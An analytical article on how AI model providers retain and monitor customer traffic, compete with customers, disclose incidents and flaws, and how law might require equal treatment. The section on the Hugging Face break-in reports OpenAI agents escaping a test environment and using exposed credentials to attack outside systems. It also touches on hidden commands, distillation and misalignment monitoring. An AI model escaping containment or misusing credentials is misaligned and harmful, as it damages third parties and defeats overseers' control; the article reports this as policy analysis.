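Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of this safety rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests of the model because the rule would have kept its private questions on Anthropic's servers.

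The article also cites an August risk report in which Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular with customers who were used to zero retention, and acknowledged that it could lose business if its rivals had no such rule. This makes a commercial motive for the rule less likely, because Anthropic was risking sales to banks and hospitals and already had plenty of data from its own products.

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a way to monitor its best models without keeping customers' content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's policy of requiring data logs. Anthropic soon announced a similar system, a change that CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes to pushback from enterprises. In this case, competition between providers gave customers more control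 over their data.

### Monitoring data that stays with the customer

With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing system, the customer stores the content on its own infrastructure, and OpenAI's software scans related interactions for patterns (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). If the software finds one, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI's staff learn only the type of activity and its severity. The customer can investigate and decide whether to send OpenAI more information.

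Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and sends flags to their security teams. Anthropic began introducing it in phases in autumn 2026 and meanwhile offers zero data retention on the Fable models to customers it considers eligible.

This temporary offer treats products built on Claude differently from Anthropic's own. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the offer to customers' "own internal business applications". A company that builds a product on Claude can extend the offer to its business customers only under terms agreed with Anthropic. If a bank is eligible, its programmers may be able to use Claude Code without retention, while the maker of a rival coding assistant built on Claude needs Anthropic's agreement before it can offer the bank the same.

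The restriction could have a safety reason, because Anthropic knows less about people who reach Claude through another company. It seems unlikely to make the bank's programmers less safe, but the rival could lose a sale because of it. Anthropic says it is working to support more outside products, and two makers of coding agents, Cognition and Factory, endorsed the new system. Cognition said that with it, "customer data and identities never leave our side".

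Neither company says in its announcement whether its software can compare data held by different customers. Anthropic says effective detection means comparing activity "across time and accounts", but the ten products in the jailbreaking example would belong to ten companies with separate storage and encryption keys. If the software can't compare their data, the private systems will miss some of the attacks that best justified keeping it.

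### What each side can see

The private systems send flags to the customer partly because the customer can interpret them. If a provider's software flags 40 requests to find weaknesses in a payment system, the customer may know that the user has a contract to test that system, or that the user's account is two days old and was paid for with a stolen card.

The startup, however, can't see that the same person made similar requests through nine other products. It may also be reluctant to block a paying customer, and if the startup itself is behind the misuse, it learns from the alert that it should be more careful. As partial protection, OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act.

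Providers now pass on more signals than a bare refusal. A developer can give OpenAI the address of a server it runs, and OpenAI will notify that server when its misalignment monitoring raises an alert. OpenAI's *Safety* lists what the developer can then retrieve:

- the time of the alert and the model involved
- codes that identify the request and the response
- a category: unintended data transfer, unintended data access, destructive activity or other
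- whether OpenAI registered a block on the request
- a short reason based on the category

OpenAI leaves the reason blank in alerts to customers with zero retention, though some of them can temporarily get a generated explanation. The alerts also have no field for related activity in other companies' products. The developer can find the affected work in its own records, but it can't learn from the alert whether its user is part of a wider attack.

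Developers can use Anthropic's user profiles to attribute requests to individual users. According to Anthropic's *User Profiles*, a profile can include the user's country, a hash of their email address and their account status. The developer supplies these details, and Anthropic doesn't verify them. A profile can also represent a company that the developer resells Claude to.

OpenAI gives users of its own apps more control over misalignment alerts than it gives API customers. Its *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* says that people using ChatGPT or Codex can often read the findings and let the agent continue. In the API, no one can resume a stopped conversation. OpenAI may be cautious because an agent running through the API often has no person watching it, and stopping is safer if the alert is correct. But a developer who loses hours of work to false alarms could move to OpenAI's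 older Chat Completions API, which this system doesn't monitor, and the developer's users would then have less protection.

### What a competing customer gives up

A coding assistant's requests also include the startup's instructions and tool list, so a competitor who read a month of them would learn how the product works, where it fails and which new features users have started to adopt.

Zero retention hides most of this content but not the metadata, such as the number of tokens in each request. If a startup's usage grows from 2 billion tokens in January to 3 billion in February and 4.5 billion in March, the provider can tell from its billing records that the product is growing by 50% a month. If the startup sends safety identifiers, the provider can also count its active users. At its developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI gave plaques to customers that had passed 10 billion, 100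 billion or 1 trillion tokens, so it was tracking their total usage.

In its Gemini API terms, Google promises not to use prompts or responses from paid use to improve its products. The promise does not cover what Google calls "usage details", which include token counts, quality measurements and how often safety filters act. These fall under Google's general privacy policy.

Hashed email addresses could also let a provider work out which of its own users use a rival startup's product. If both companies hash addresses in the same way, the same address produces the same code in each company's records. The startup can prevent this by adding a secret value before hashing, but that also stops the provider from recognising the same attacker in two products. An intermediary can add another layer of protection, as OpenRouter does by accepting a pseudonym for each user and never forwarding the original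 pseudonym to the provider.

A startup that worries about revealing its customers may leave out user identifiers. All its users can then lose access because of one user's misuse, as with OpenAI's cybersecurity checks, and finding the person responsible takes longer. Competition could plausibly weaken safety in this way, but no one has published figures on whether competing developers use identifiers less often than others.

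### Catching misuse and enforcing the contract

All three providers say they use monitoring data to catch misuse, and cases such as the espionage campaign show that they do. They also use it to enforce their rules on competition. Anthropic knew that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, and in January 2026 someone identified xAI's engineers among Cursor's users.

The most detailed example is from February 2026, when Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with the model. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still distilling Claude, and saw it redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. By monitoring to enforce its contract, Anthropic thus also learned what a competitor was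 working on before it released its product.

The providers' terms differ on whether they can use monitoring logs to enforce their bans on developing competing models. OpenAI says its logs help it enforce its usage policies "and agreements", which include the ban. Google says it logs paid Gemini API traffic only to enforce its Prohibited Use Policy and meet legal duties. Its ban on competing models is in a different document, so on a literal reading it couldn't use these logs to enforce that ban.

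Anthropic's position is less clear. Its June announcement promised not to use the data retained from Fable and Mythos for "any non-safety-related purpose", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, an online discussion posted by lebovic. But Anthropic counts its distillation classifier among Fable 5's safeguards, so it could say that searching for customers who copy its model is safety work. Sometimes it would be right, since a copy may lack the original's protections. The label would fit less well if Anthropic searched for startups that had only built a competing application.

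### Planning rival products

A more serious accusation is that providers could study their customers' traffic to decide which products to build. There is no public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has used API customers' logged conversations this way. Their terms for paying API customers also forbid the providers from training on customer content without permission.

Launching a product after customers have launched similar ones doesn't prove much either. Anthropic launched Claude Code after startups had shown that coding assistants would sell, but it could have learned that from the news. Claude Code grew out of a tool that an Anthropic engineer had built for internal use. Providers also learn from their own applications, so they have less need for a competing customer's logs. Such logs would probably be most valuable in a specialised market the provider hasn't entered, such as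 software for insurance claims.

Google's terms allow it to use content from the free tier of its Gemini API to "provide, improve, and develop" its products, except for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Human reviewers may also read this content. A startup that tests its first prototype on the free tier could therefore be giving Google its instructions and ideas, along with permission to use them in developing products.

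Anthropic has analysed paying customers' traffic in aggregate. For its Economic Index report of September 2025, it used automated tools to sort a million API conversations by the kind of work involved, and found that about 44% concerned computing and mathematics. Its retention policy allows it to anonymise a business's data for research or statistics if the contract permits. Anthropic published the results, so its customers could read them, but a company that can do this analysis can also do a more detailed one for its own use, and customers would have no way of knowing.

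Anthropic also left all data from Team, Enterprise and API customers out of a pilot called Anthropic Insights, in which it ran analyses for outside researchers. It analyzed about 250,000 conversations each for Stanford, Oxford and METR.

### Who checks the barriers

The providers' published safeguards mostly restrict who can read conversations. Anthropic uses approved reviewers and an access log, and eligible customers can see records of access to their data. Google says its reviewers can reach flagged content only through an internal platform built for that purpose. These measures would make it risky for a product manager to browse a rival's prompts, but they barely cover token counts or reports that combine many customers' data.

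Outsiders have checked only part of this. All three companies hire auditors for SOC 2 reports, which examine whether a company's security controls work as it describes them. Such an audit can confirm that only approved staff have access to a database, but it doesn't normally cover whether the provider's strategy team has used the data in it. DeepLearning.AI's article noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its new private monitoring system. It added that a promise that employees can't see the data doesn't rule out access by the company's software.

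An auditor could test the claim more directly. Anthropic's access log should show who opened a competing customer's conversations and why. The auditor could compare these entries with real safety investigations, then search the product team's planning documents for facts that could only have come from customers' traffic. European investigators looked into the same question at Amazon.

### Amazon and its sellers

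Amazon runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also sells goods there itself. Its marketplace business had data on how many units each seller had shipped, how much money they had made and how many people had viewed their offers. Amazon's policy barred employees from using an individual seller's data to compete with that seller, and one of its lawyers told the US Congress in July 2019 that the company did not do so.

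In April 2020, The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees had found ways around the policy. Some had used "aggregate" data on products sold almost entirely by one seller. One employee obtained detailed sales figures for a car-boot organiser before Amazon launched its own version. A small company, Fortem, accounted for more than 99% of those sales. Politico reported in 2021 that an internal audit had warned Amazon's leaders in 2015 that about 4,700 employees on the retail side had unauthorised access to seller data.

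The European Commission opened its investigation in July 2019 and set out its preliminary view in November 2020. It found that large amounts of non-public seller data flowed into the automated systems of Amazon's retail business, which used the data to set its own offers and make strategic decisions, such as which products to sell. The Commission was concerned that Amazon could avoid the normal risks of retail by concentrating on products its sellers had already shown to be popular.

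The case ended on 20 December 2022 without a finding that Amazon had broken the law. Amazon disagreed with the Commission's view but made a legally binding commitment not to use non-public data from sellers' activities in its competing retail business. The commitment covers both individual and aggregated data, and use by both employees and automated systems. It lasts five years, and an independent trustee monitors it. If Amazon breaks it, the Commission can fine the company up to 10% of its annual turnover without first proving a breach of competition law.

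The EU's Digital Markets Act turned a similar promise into a general rule for the large platforms it designates as gatekeepers. Since March 2024, Article 6(2) has banned them from using non-public data from business users to compete with those users. The ban covers aggregated data and data generated by the business users' own customers. The law's original list of services included cloud computing and virtual assistants but did not name AI models or their APIs.

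Both sets of rules let a company collect data but restrict how it uses the data. That approach would suit AI providers, because a ban on collection would stop them from finding attacks spread over many requests. The rule on aggregated data would matter too, because if one startup sends most of a provider's traffic about insurance claims, a report on "insurance customers" is mainly a report on that startup.

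### When a cloud company holds the logs

Many developers reach a model through a cloud company, which may also train models and sell applications. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on three partnerships between cloud companies and model developers: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others couldn't get. The staff were concerned about the effects on competition but did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law or misused the information.

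The report was about information passing from model developers to their cloud partners, not application developers' prompts, but the same cloud companies now store some of those prompts too. When a startup uses Claude Fable 5 through Google Cloud, Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days, solely to monitor for abuse. Google says the startup must also agree to share this data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's software scans the data there. Google's documentation says both Google and the model's provider use automated tools to analyse the logs. If the startup sells a coding assistant, two companies that sell competing assistants therefore scan its traffic.

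## What customers are told about incidents and flaws

A model provider that scans a startup's traffic may notice a problem before the startup does. Providers also learn about problems from their own tests, their own apps and other customers. Who finds out first and who else needs to know depends on the problem.

| What happened | Who usually learns first | Who else needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A security breach at the provider or one of its suppliers | The breached company | Customers whose data the attacker took |
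| A flaw in the model | The provider's testers, outside researchers or a customer | Every developer that uses the model |
| Harm in the provider's own app | The provider or its users | Developers whose products run on the same model |
| Harm in a customer's product | The product's users or outside testers | The provider, and developers of similar products |

The provider's double role as supplier and competitor matters most for flaws in the model. A software company can usually patch a flaw, but retraining a model takes longer, and until the retraining is finished, developers can only restrict what the model can do in their products.

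Suppose a startup's assistant encounters 10,000 hidden commands a month, and a new model version obeys 2% of them, resulting in 200 successful attacks. If the startup can stop 90% of these by having a person approve any message that leaves the company, an immediate warning would let it cut the month's total to 20. A provider that warned its own coding team immediately but waited a month to warn customers would leave the rival startup's users exposed to 180 preventable attacks. There is no public evidence that a provider has done this, but outsiders would struggle to detect it.

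Providers have a good reason to keep flaws secret, because attackers can use a description of an unfixed flaw. If a provider warns 5,000 customers and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the warning, the chance of at least one leak is over 99%. With 50 customers, it is about 5%. When OpenAI offered rewards in 2025 for ways around its biology safeguards, it required participants to sign non-disclosure agreements.

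### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Providers may choose another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

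Under the code, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as harm to health or property. These periods start when the provider learns that its model was involved. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response. An analysis of the cause would probably help other developers most, but the provider can leave it until the final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

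These reports go to the authorities. Providers must tell application developers how to report incidents, but the code's commitment on incidents doesn't require providers to warn developers when one occurs. Developers may still learn something indirectly, because a serious incident can oblige the provider to update its safety report on the model. The provider must publish a summary of that report if publication is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks, though it can remove sensitive commercial information first.

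California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers fewer events. Its "critical safety incidents" include loss of control over a frontier model, if this causes death or injury, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Most flaws that worry a coding startup would not qualify. According to the text on the legal site CounselStack, developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

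The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, so customers may not be able to tell which model failed. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. API customers can file reports, as can any member of the public, but the office has to review only those from frontier developers.

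New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the day that summary is due. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the department can pass incident reports to other government bodies. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, only the attorney general can enforce the act, so customers can't sue under it if a provider fails to report.

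The governor's agreement with legislators on the original bill also covered models modified by an unaffiliated company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a passage that lets the developer describe the limits of what it knows about an incident involving such a model. That is sensible, since a provider often can't see what happened inside a customer's product.

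| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Must the provider tell API customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | AI Office and national authorities | 2 to 15 days | No |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency | No |
| EU data protection law | The business customer | Without undue delay | Yes, for breaches of personal data it processes for them |

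The last row is an older rule that covers any company processing personal data for another company, as API providers usually do. If an attacker steals an EU startup's user conversations from its provider, the provider should therefore tell the startup. The startup has no similar right to be told that a model has started obeying more hidden commands. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer by requiring makers of software and connected devices to tell affected users about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. But it mostly leaves out services that run only in the cloud, as closed models usually do.

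### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training attacks one of OpenAI's internal servers |
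| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage. OpenAI repairs the server and reports the flaw to the maker of its software |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in. OpenAI contacts it to ask whether OpenAI is affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies a further attack on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and discovers that its own agents were responsible |
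| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were involved |

Hugging Face thus announced the attack four days before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI didn't hide the break-in from Hugging Face, and it told the public within a day of making the connection. Working out what the agents were doing took longer, 16 days from the outage. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face promised to contact any affected customers and partners directly. OpenAI's technical report describes other third parties whose exposed credentials the agents had used.

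API customers also had reason to want details. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, but OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were using by August, was also involved. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and it says its production safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Even so, a startup that lets Sol work unsupervised overnight would want to know what unsafe steps Sol might take to finish a task.

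At first, customers had little information. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its first post and promised more within weeks, while Hugging Face had published a 23-page report. OpenAI's Codex team may have learned more from colleagues, but nothing public shows whether it did.

If the five-day limit in the EU code applied and ran from 20 July, OpenAI's report to the authorities was due on 25 July, four days after its public statement. Whether the break-in met SB 53's definition is less clear, since no injuries were reported.

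California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (LAist, 2026) reports that the state blames the hack on a lack of safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta calling it one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that every major AI lab faced it. Lawsuits may push companies to improve safeguards, but they also give providers a reason to say less about incidents, because a frank account can be used as evidence against them.

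### A breach that exposed API customers

The second case began at Mixpanel, an analytics company that supplied OpenAI. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had copied data about people who used OpenAI's website for API customers. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says Mixpanel told OpenAI it was investigating, but did not send OpenAI the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day and began contacting the people and organisations affected.

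The stolen data included names, email addresses, rough locations and account identifiers, but no prompts, passwords or API keys. The main danger was phishing. An attacker who knew that someone managed a startup's OpenAI account could send them a convincing email asking for the API key, then use it to run up bills or misuse the model in the startup's name. OpenAI warned customers about such emails.

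OpenAI's first notice said the breach affected API users. On 19 December, OpenAI added that it also affected some ChatGPT users, and said it had notified them at the same time as everyone else. There is no sign that OpenAI treated competing customers worse. Most of the delay happened before OpenAI had the data, when it depended on Mixpanel for information, much as a startup depends on OpenAI. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel afterwards, but few startups could drop their model provider as easily.

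### The teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o

In the third case, the harmful product belonged to a customer. FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sold a talking teddy bear called Kumma that ran on GPT-4o, according to The Nightly's *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported that researchers at PIRG, an American consumer group, found that the bear gave advice on finding and lighting matches and talked in depth about sex.

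PIRG announced on 14 November 2025 that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). OpenAI said in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* that its rules for protecting minors apply to every API developer and that it monitors and enforces them. But it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG had published its findings, so either OpenAI's monitoring had missed the toy's conversations or OpenAI had seen a problem and not yet acted.

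OpenAI had already warned that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It wrote this in August 2025, when the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued it over the app. Some of PIRG's conversations with the toys lasted up to an hour, and Kumma discussed more graphic subjects in these. A toymaker that read OpenAI's post could have limited the length of conversations, but the post was about ChatGPT, and a small company might not have realised that it also applied to a teddy bear.

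OpenAI had a commercial interest in toys, as it had announced a partnership with the toymaker Mattel that June, but protecting children is enough to explain the suspension. The effect on safety is harder to judge. FoloToy said it would withdraw Kumma for a safety audit, and AFP later reported that the toy was using a chatbot platform owned by ByteDance. Children were safer while the toy was off sale, but PIRG's tests of the GPT-4o version couldn't show how the new version would behave. None of the three AI laws would clearly have required a report, because PIRG found the problem in tests rather than through an injury to a child.

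### What METR could not publish

Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment to avoid speeding up other AI developers. This is the clearest case of a provider withholding safety evidence from rivals. According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the material METR received included data on training runs and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff.

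METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms were better than those for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which Anthropic could have vetoed entirely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reported that Anthropic made no redactions. They based the review only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and described it as relatively lightweight.

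*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of another part of the same risk report. In public, Anthropic said AI was making its research much faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In private, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but left out how close the figure was to two.

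Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so outside evaluators should see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that this is enough in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). The science of measuring whether people could lose control of AI is still immature, and Cotra argues that nobody can develop good safety standards for this risk by relying on judgements whose basis is hidden.

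For most API customers, the immediate loss was probably small. A coding startup can decide which commands need approval without knowing how fast Anthropic's research is moving. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding information customers do need, such as why a model learned to ignore instructions, because an explanation might reveal how Anthropic trains its models. An evaluator could tell customers about the behaviour and leave out the training details.

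### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

Sharing information with rivals also carries a legal risk. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and plaintiffs can use exchanges of sensitive business information as evidence of an agreement between competitors.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that the industry slow AI development to improve safety, and leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say this amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an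 antitrust exemption.

Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and doesn't accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam Altman then said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs present Amodei's remark as a sign that the companies knew of the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. A cautious lawyer could conclude that even asking whether a safety discussion is legal might be used against the company.

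The suit is about how fast companies improve their products, which is very different from warning someone about a flaw. In 2014, the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. A 2015 statute added an antitrust exemption for such sharing, though Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025. The exemption is less certain to cover sharing information about a chatbot that gives bad advice to teenagers, since no one has attacked a computer system.

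Warnings from a supplier to a customer normally carry less antitrust risk than conversations between competitors. When the customer also sells a competing product, the content of the warning matters more. If Anthropic told a coding startup that a certain Claude version was too prone to following hidden instructions, the warning would be hard to call a restraint of trade. But if Anthropic added that it was delaying the next version of Claude Code by a month, it would be revealing its plans to a rival. A provider could reduce the risk by sending all its customers the same technical notice.

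### Who can join the sharing bodies

AI companies already exchange some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities of their models. Members must develop frontier models, so a startup that only builds applications can't join. OpenAI could therefore hear about a flaw in Claude before the startups whose products run on Claude do.

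The group has good reasons to stay small. Other providers need to know about an attack on one company's model because it often works on theirs too, and a few large companies are less likely to leak the details than thousands of customers. But several members also sell coding agents, and most independent makers of coding agents are outside the group. The Forum's public safety guidance is general, so it doesn't replace a specific warning about the model a startup uses.

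Other schemes are more open. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, launched one in 2024. Any organisation can submit an AI incident to it and be considered for membership. Anyone can search the AI Incident Database, a separate collection of public reports. Both can help a toymaker learn from earlier failures, but providers have no duty to contribute to either.

### Microsoft's early warnings to rival security firms

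Since 2008, Microsoft has told selected security companies about flaws in its software shortly before releasing the patches, through its Active Protections Program. Many of these companies sell products that compete with Microsoft Defender. In 2025, ordinary members received the details about a day ahead, and a more trusted group several days ahead. The companies use the time to update their software to recognise attacks, which protects customers who are slow to install the patch. Microsoft benefits too, because an attack on Windows hurts its reputation whichever security product the victim was using.

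Members sign non-disclosure agreements, and Microsoft doesn't admit companies that sell attack tools. The programme has still had leaks. Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, in 2012 for disclosing confidential details. In July 2025, Microsoft investigated whether a leak had helped hackers break into its SharePoint software. The following month, it said that some Chinese companies would no longer receive sample attack code. They would get only a written description, at the same time as the patch.

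An AI provider could similarly give selected application developers the same early warning that its own product teams get. The timing would be the hardest part to copy, because members of Microsoft's program usually have to keep a secret for only days before a patch comes out, whereas a flaw in a model can last for months. The provider could instead send customers a precaution without explaining the flaw, such as advising them to require a person's approval before a particular model version sends data outside the company. Attackers would learn less from this advice if it leaked, and a startup could follow it the same day.

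## Rules for equal treatment and what they would cost

Microsoft runs its early-warning programme voluntarily and can expel members. Several proposals would instead legally require AI providers to treat customers that compete with them fairly. Most cover price, speed and access, and include safety only as a reason for exceptions, if at all.

### Vanderbilt's neutrality rule

The most detailed proposal is the draft statute that Ramzanali and Rajan attached to their January 2026 paper. They adapted its main sentence from the Communications Act of 1934, which regulates telephone companies. The statute would prohibit providers from making any "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in charges, practices or services. The practices include access, speed, rate limits (caps on how many requests a customer can send), uptime and the availability of model versions.

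Providers could still charge more for faster service. According to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*, a summary of the proposal, they just couldn't discriminate between customers who buy the same tier. The draft also forbids a provider to:

- bundle a model with a product the customer doesn't need in order to use it
- favour its own businesses, investments or partners when computing power is short
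- charge customers for switching models or using several at once
- use non-public business information from a customer's application to compete with it
- make access conditional on any of these practices.

The second ban would have mattered to Windsurf, because Anthropic said it cut Windsurf off partly because of a shortage of computing power. Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have prevented that cut-off.

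The paper extends the rule to the provider's own use of its model, but the draft is less clear on this because it covers "customers" that the provider owns or operates, and the Claude Code team isn't obviously a customer of Anthropic. The draft also sets no minimum size, and it defines a foundation model so broadly that a university offering a small speech-recognition model might have to comply.

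Providers would not have to serve companies controlled by foreign adversaries or named on certain sanctions and security lists. Another exception, for fraud, illegal activity and security incidents, is badly worded. Read literally, it frees providers from any duty to protect against these things, when it should let them treat a customer differently in order to do so. A court would probably consider a real security measure reasonable anyway, but a provider that had to decide quickly whether to block a customer would want clearer permission.

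The draft doesn't mention safety tools, warnings about model changes or information about incidents. A developer could argue that a classifier is one of the "services" a provider supplies with its model. The developer could also complain about version availability if the provider's own product got a restricted model first, as Claude Security did. The provider could reply that a rival it hadn't yet vetted was not similarly situated.

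### The Brookings articles, separation and internal barriers

In a May 2026 Brookings article, Ramzanali and Wheeler propose a similar ban on unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. They would also stop providers from cutting off customers for competing with them, and from using customers' data to build copycat products. They don't discuss safety.

The March Brookings article supports the Vanderbilt rule but opposes going as far as banning model providers from selling applications. It argues that providers bring unusual skills and resources to areas such as coding.

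Such a ban would remove a provider's reason to weaken a rival application. The United States did something similar in 1984, when it separated AT&T's local telephone companies from its long-distance business and kept the local companies out of most long-distance service. But separation would also make it harder for providers to detect misuse and faults in their models. Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign in Claude Code, its own product, and complaints from users of its own apps helped to reveal faults in its models. A provider without applications would depend on its API customers to report such problems.

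A milder version would keep both businesses in one company but put a barrier between them and have outsiders check it. BT, the former British telephone monopoly, agreed to this in 2005. It created a division called Openreach to supply its network to rivals and to BT's own retail business on the same terms, using the same systems and timescales. In 2017, the regulator Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had wrongly reduced compensation to other telecoms companies for late installations. That year BT also agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company, because Ofcom thought BT still had too much influence over it. The barrier gave Ofcom something specific to check, but it didn't prevent mistreatment by itself.

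An information barrier at an AI provider should block commercial information, such as a rival's prompts and growth figures, but not safety information. If the model team could no longer warn the provider's own coding team about a flaw, the provider's coding product would be as unprotected as its rivals' products. Sending the same warning to outside developers would be better.

| Proposal or law | Price, speed and access | Safety tools | Change notices | Incident information |
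|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramzanali and Rajan | Yes | Not named, but possibly a "service" | No | No |
| Ramzanali and Wheeler | Yes | No | No | No |
| Brookings, March 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Separation | Removes one motive for discrimination | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Barriers with outside audit | If the terms include them | If the terms include them | If the terms include them | If the terms include them |
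| EU AI Act's documentation duty | No | No | Updated documents, but no notice period | No |

### What US antitrust law can do

In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court considered much the same conduct that Economides had modelled. A customer of AT&T claimed that Verizon had filled rivals' orders for connections to its local network late or not at all, to discourage people from using those rivals. Telecoms regulators had already acted, and Verizon had paid a total of $13 million to the government and competitors.

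The court ruled that this was not an antitrust violation. Even a monopolist generally has no duty to help its competitors, and the court was cautious about creating one because forced sharing can discourage companies from investing, judges are badly placed to set prices and terms, and negotiations between rivals can lead to collusion.

The court left a narrow exception based on *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains had ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell lift tickets to that rival even at full price. Its willingness to give up profitable sales suggested that it was trying to harm the rival. Verizon, by contrast, had shared its network only because a statute forced it to.

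A provider that cuts off an API customer looks more like the ski company, since it had been selling that customer access voluntarily and at a profit. But the customer would also have to show that the provider had monopoly power or was close to getting it. That would be difficult while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell competing models.

*Novell v. Microsoft* (2013) creates another obstacle. Microsoft had shown software companies how to connect their programs to parts of the upcoming Windows 95, then withdrew support for those connections. Novell, which owned the word processor WordPerfect, said Microsoft did this to help its competing Office programs. An appeals court ruled for Microsoft. It asked whether the company as a whole, including Office, had sacrificed short-term profits.

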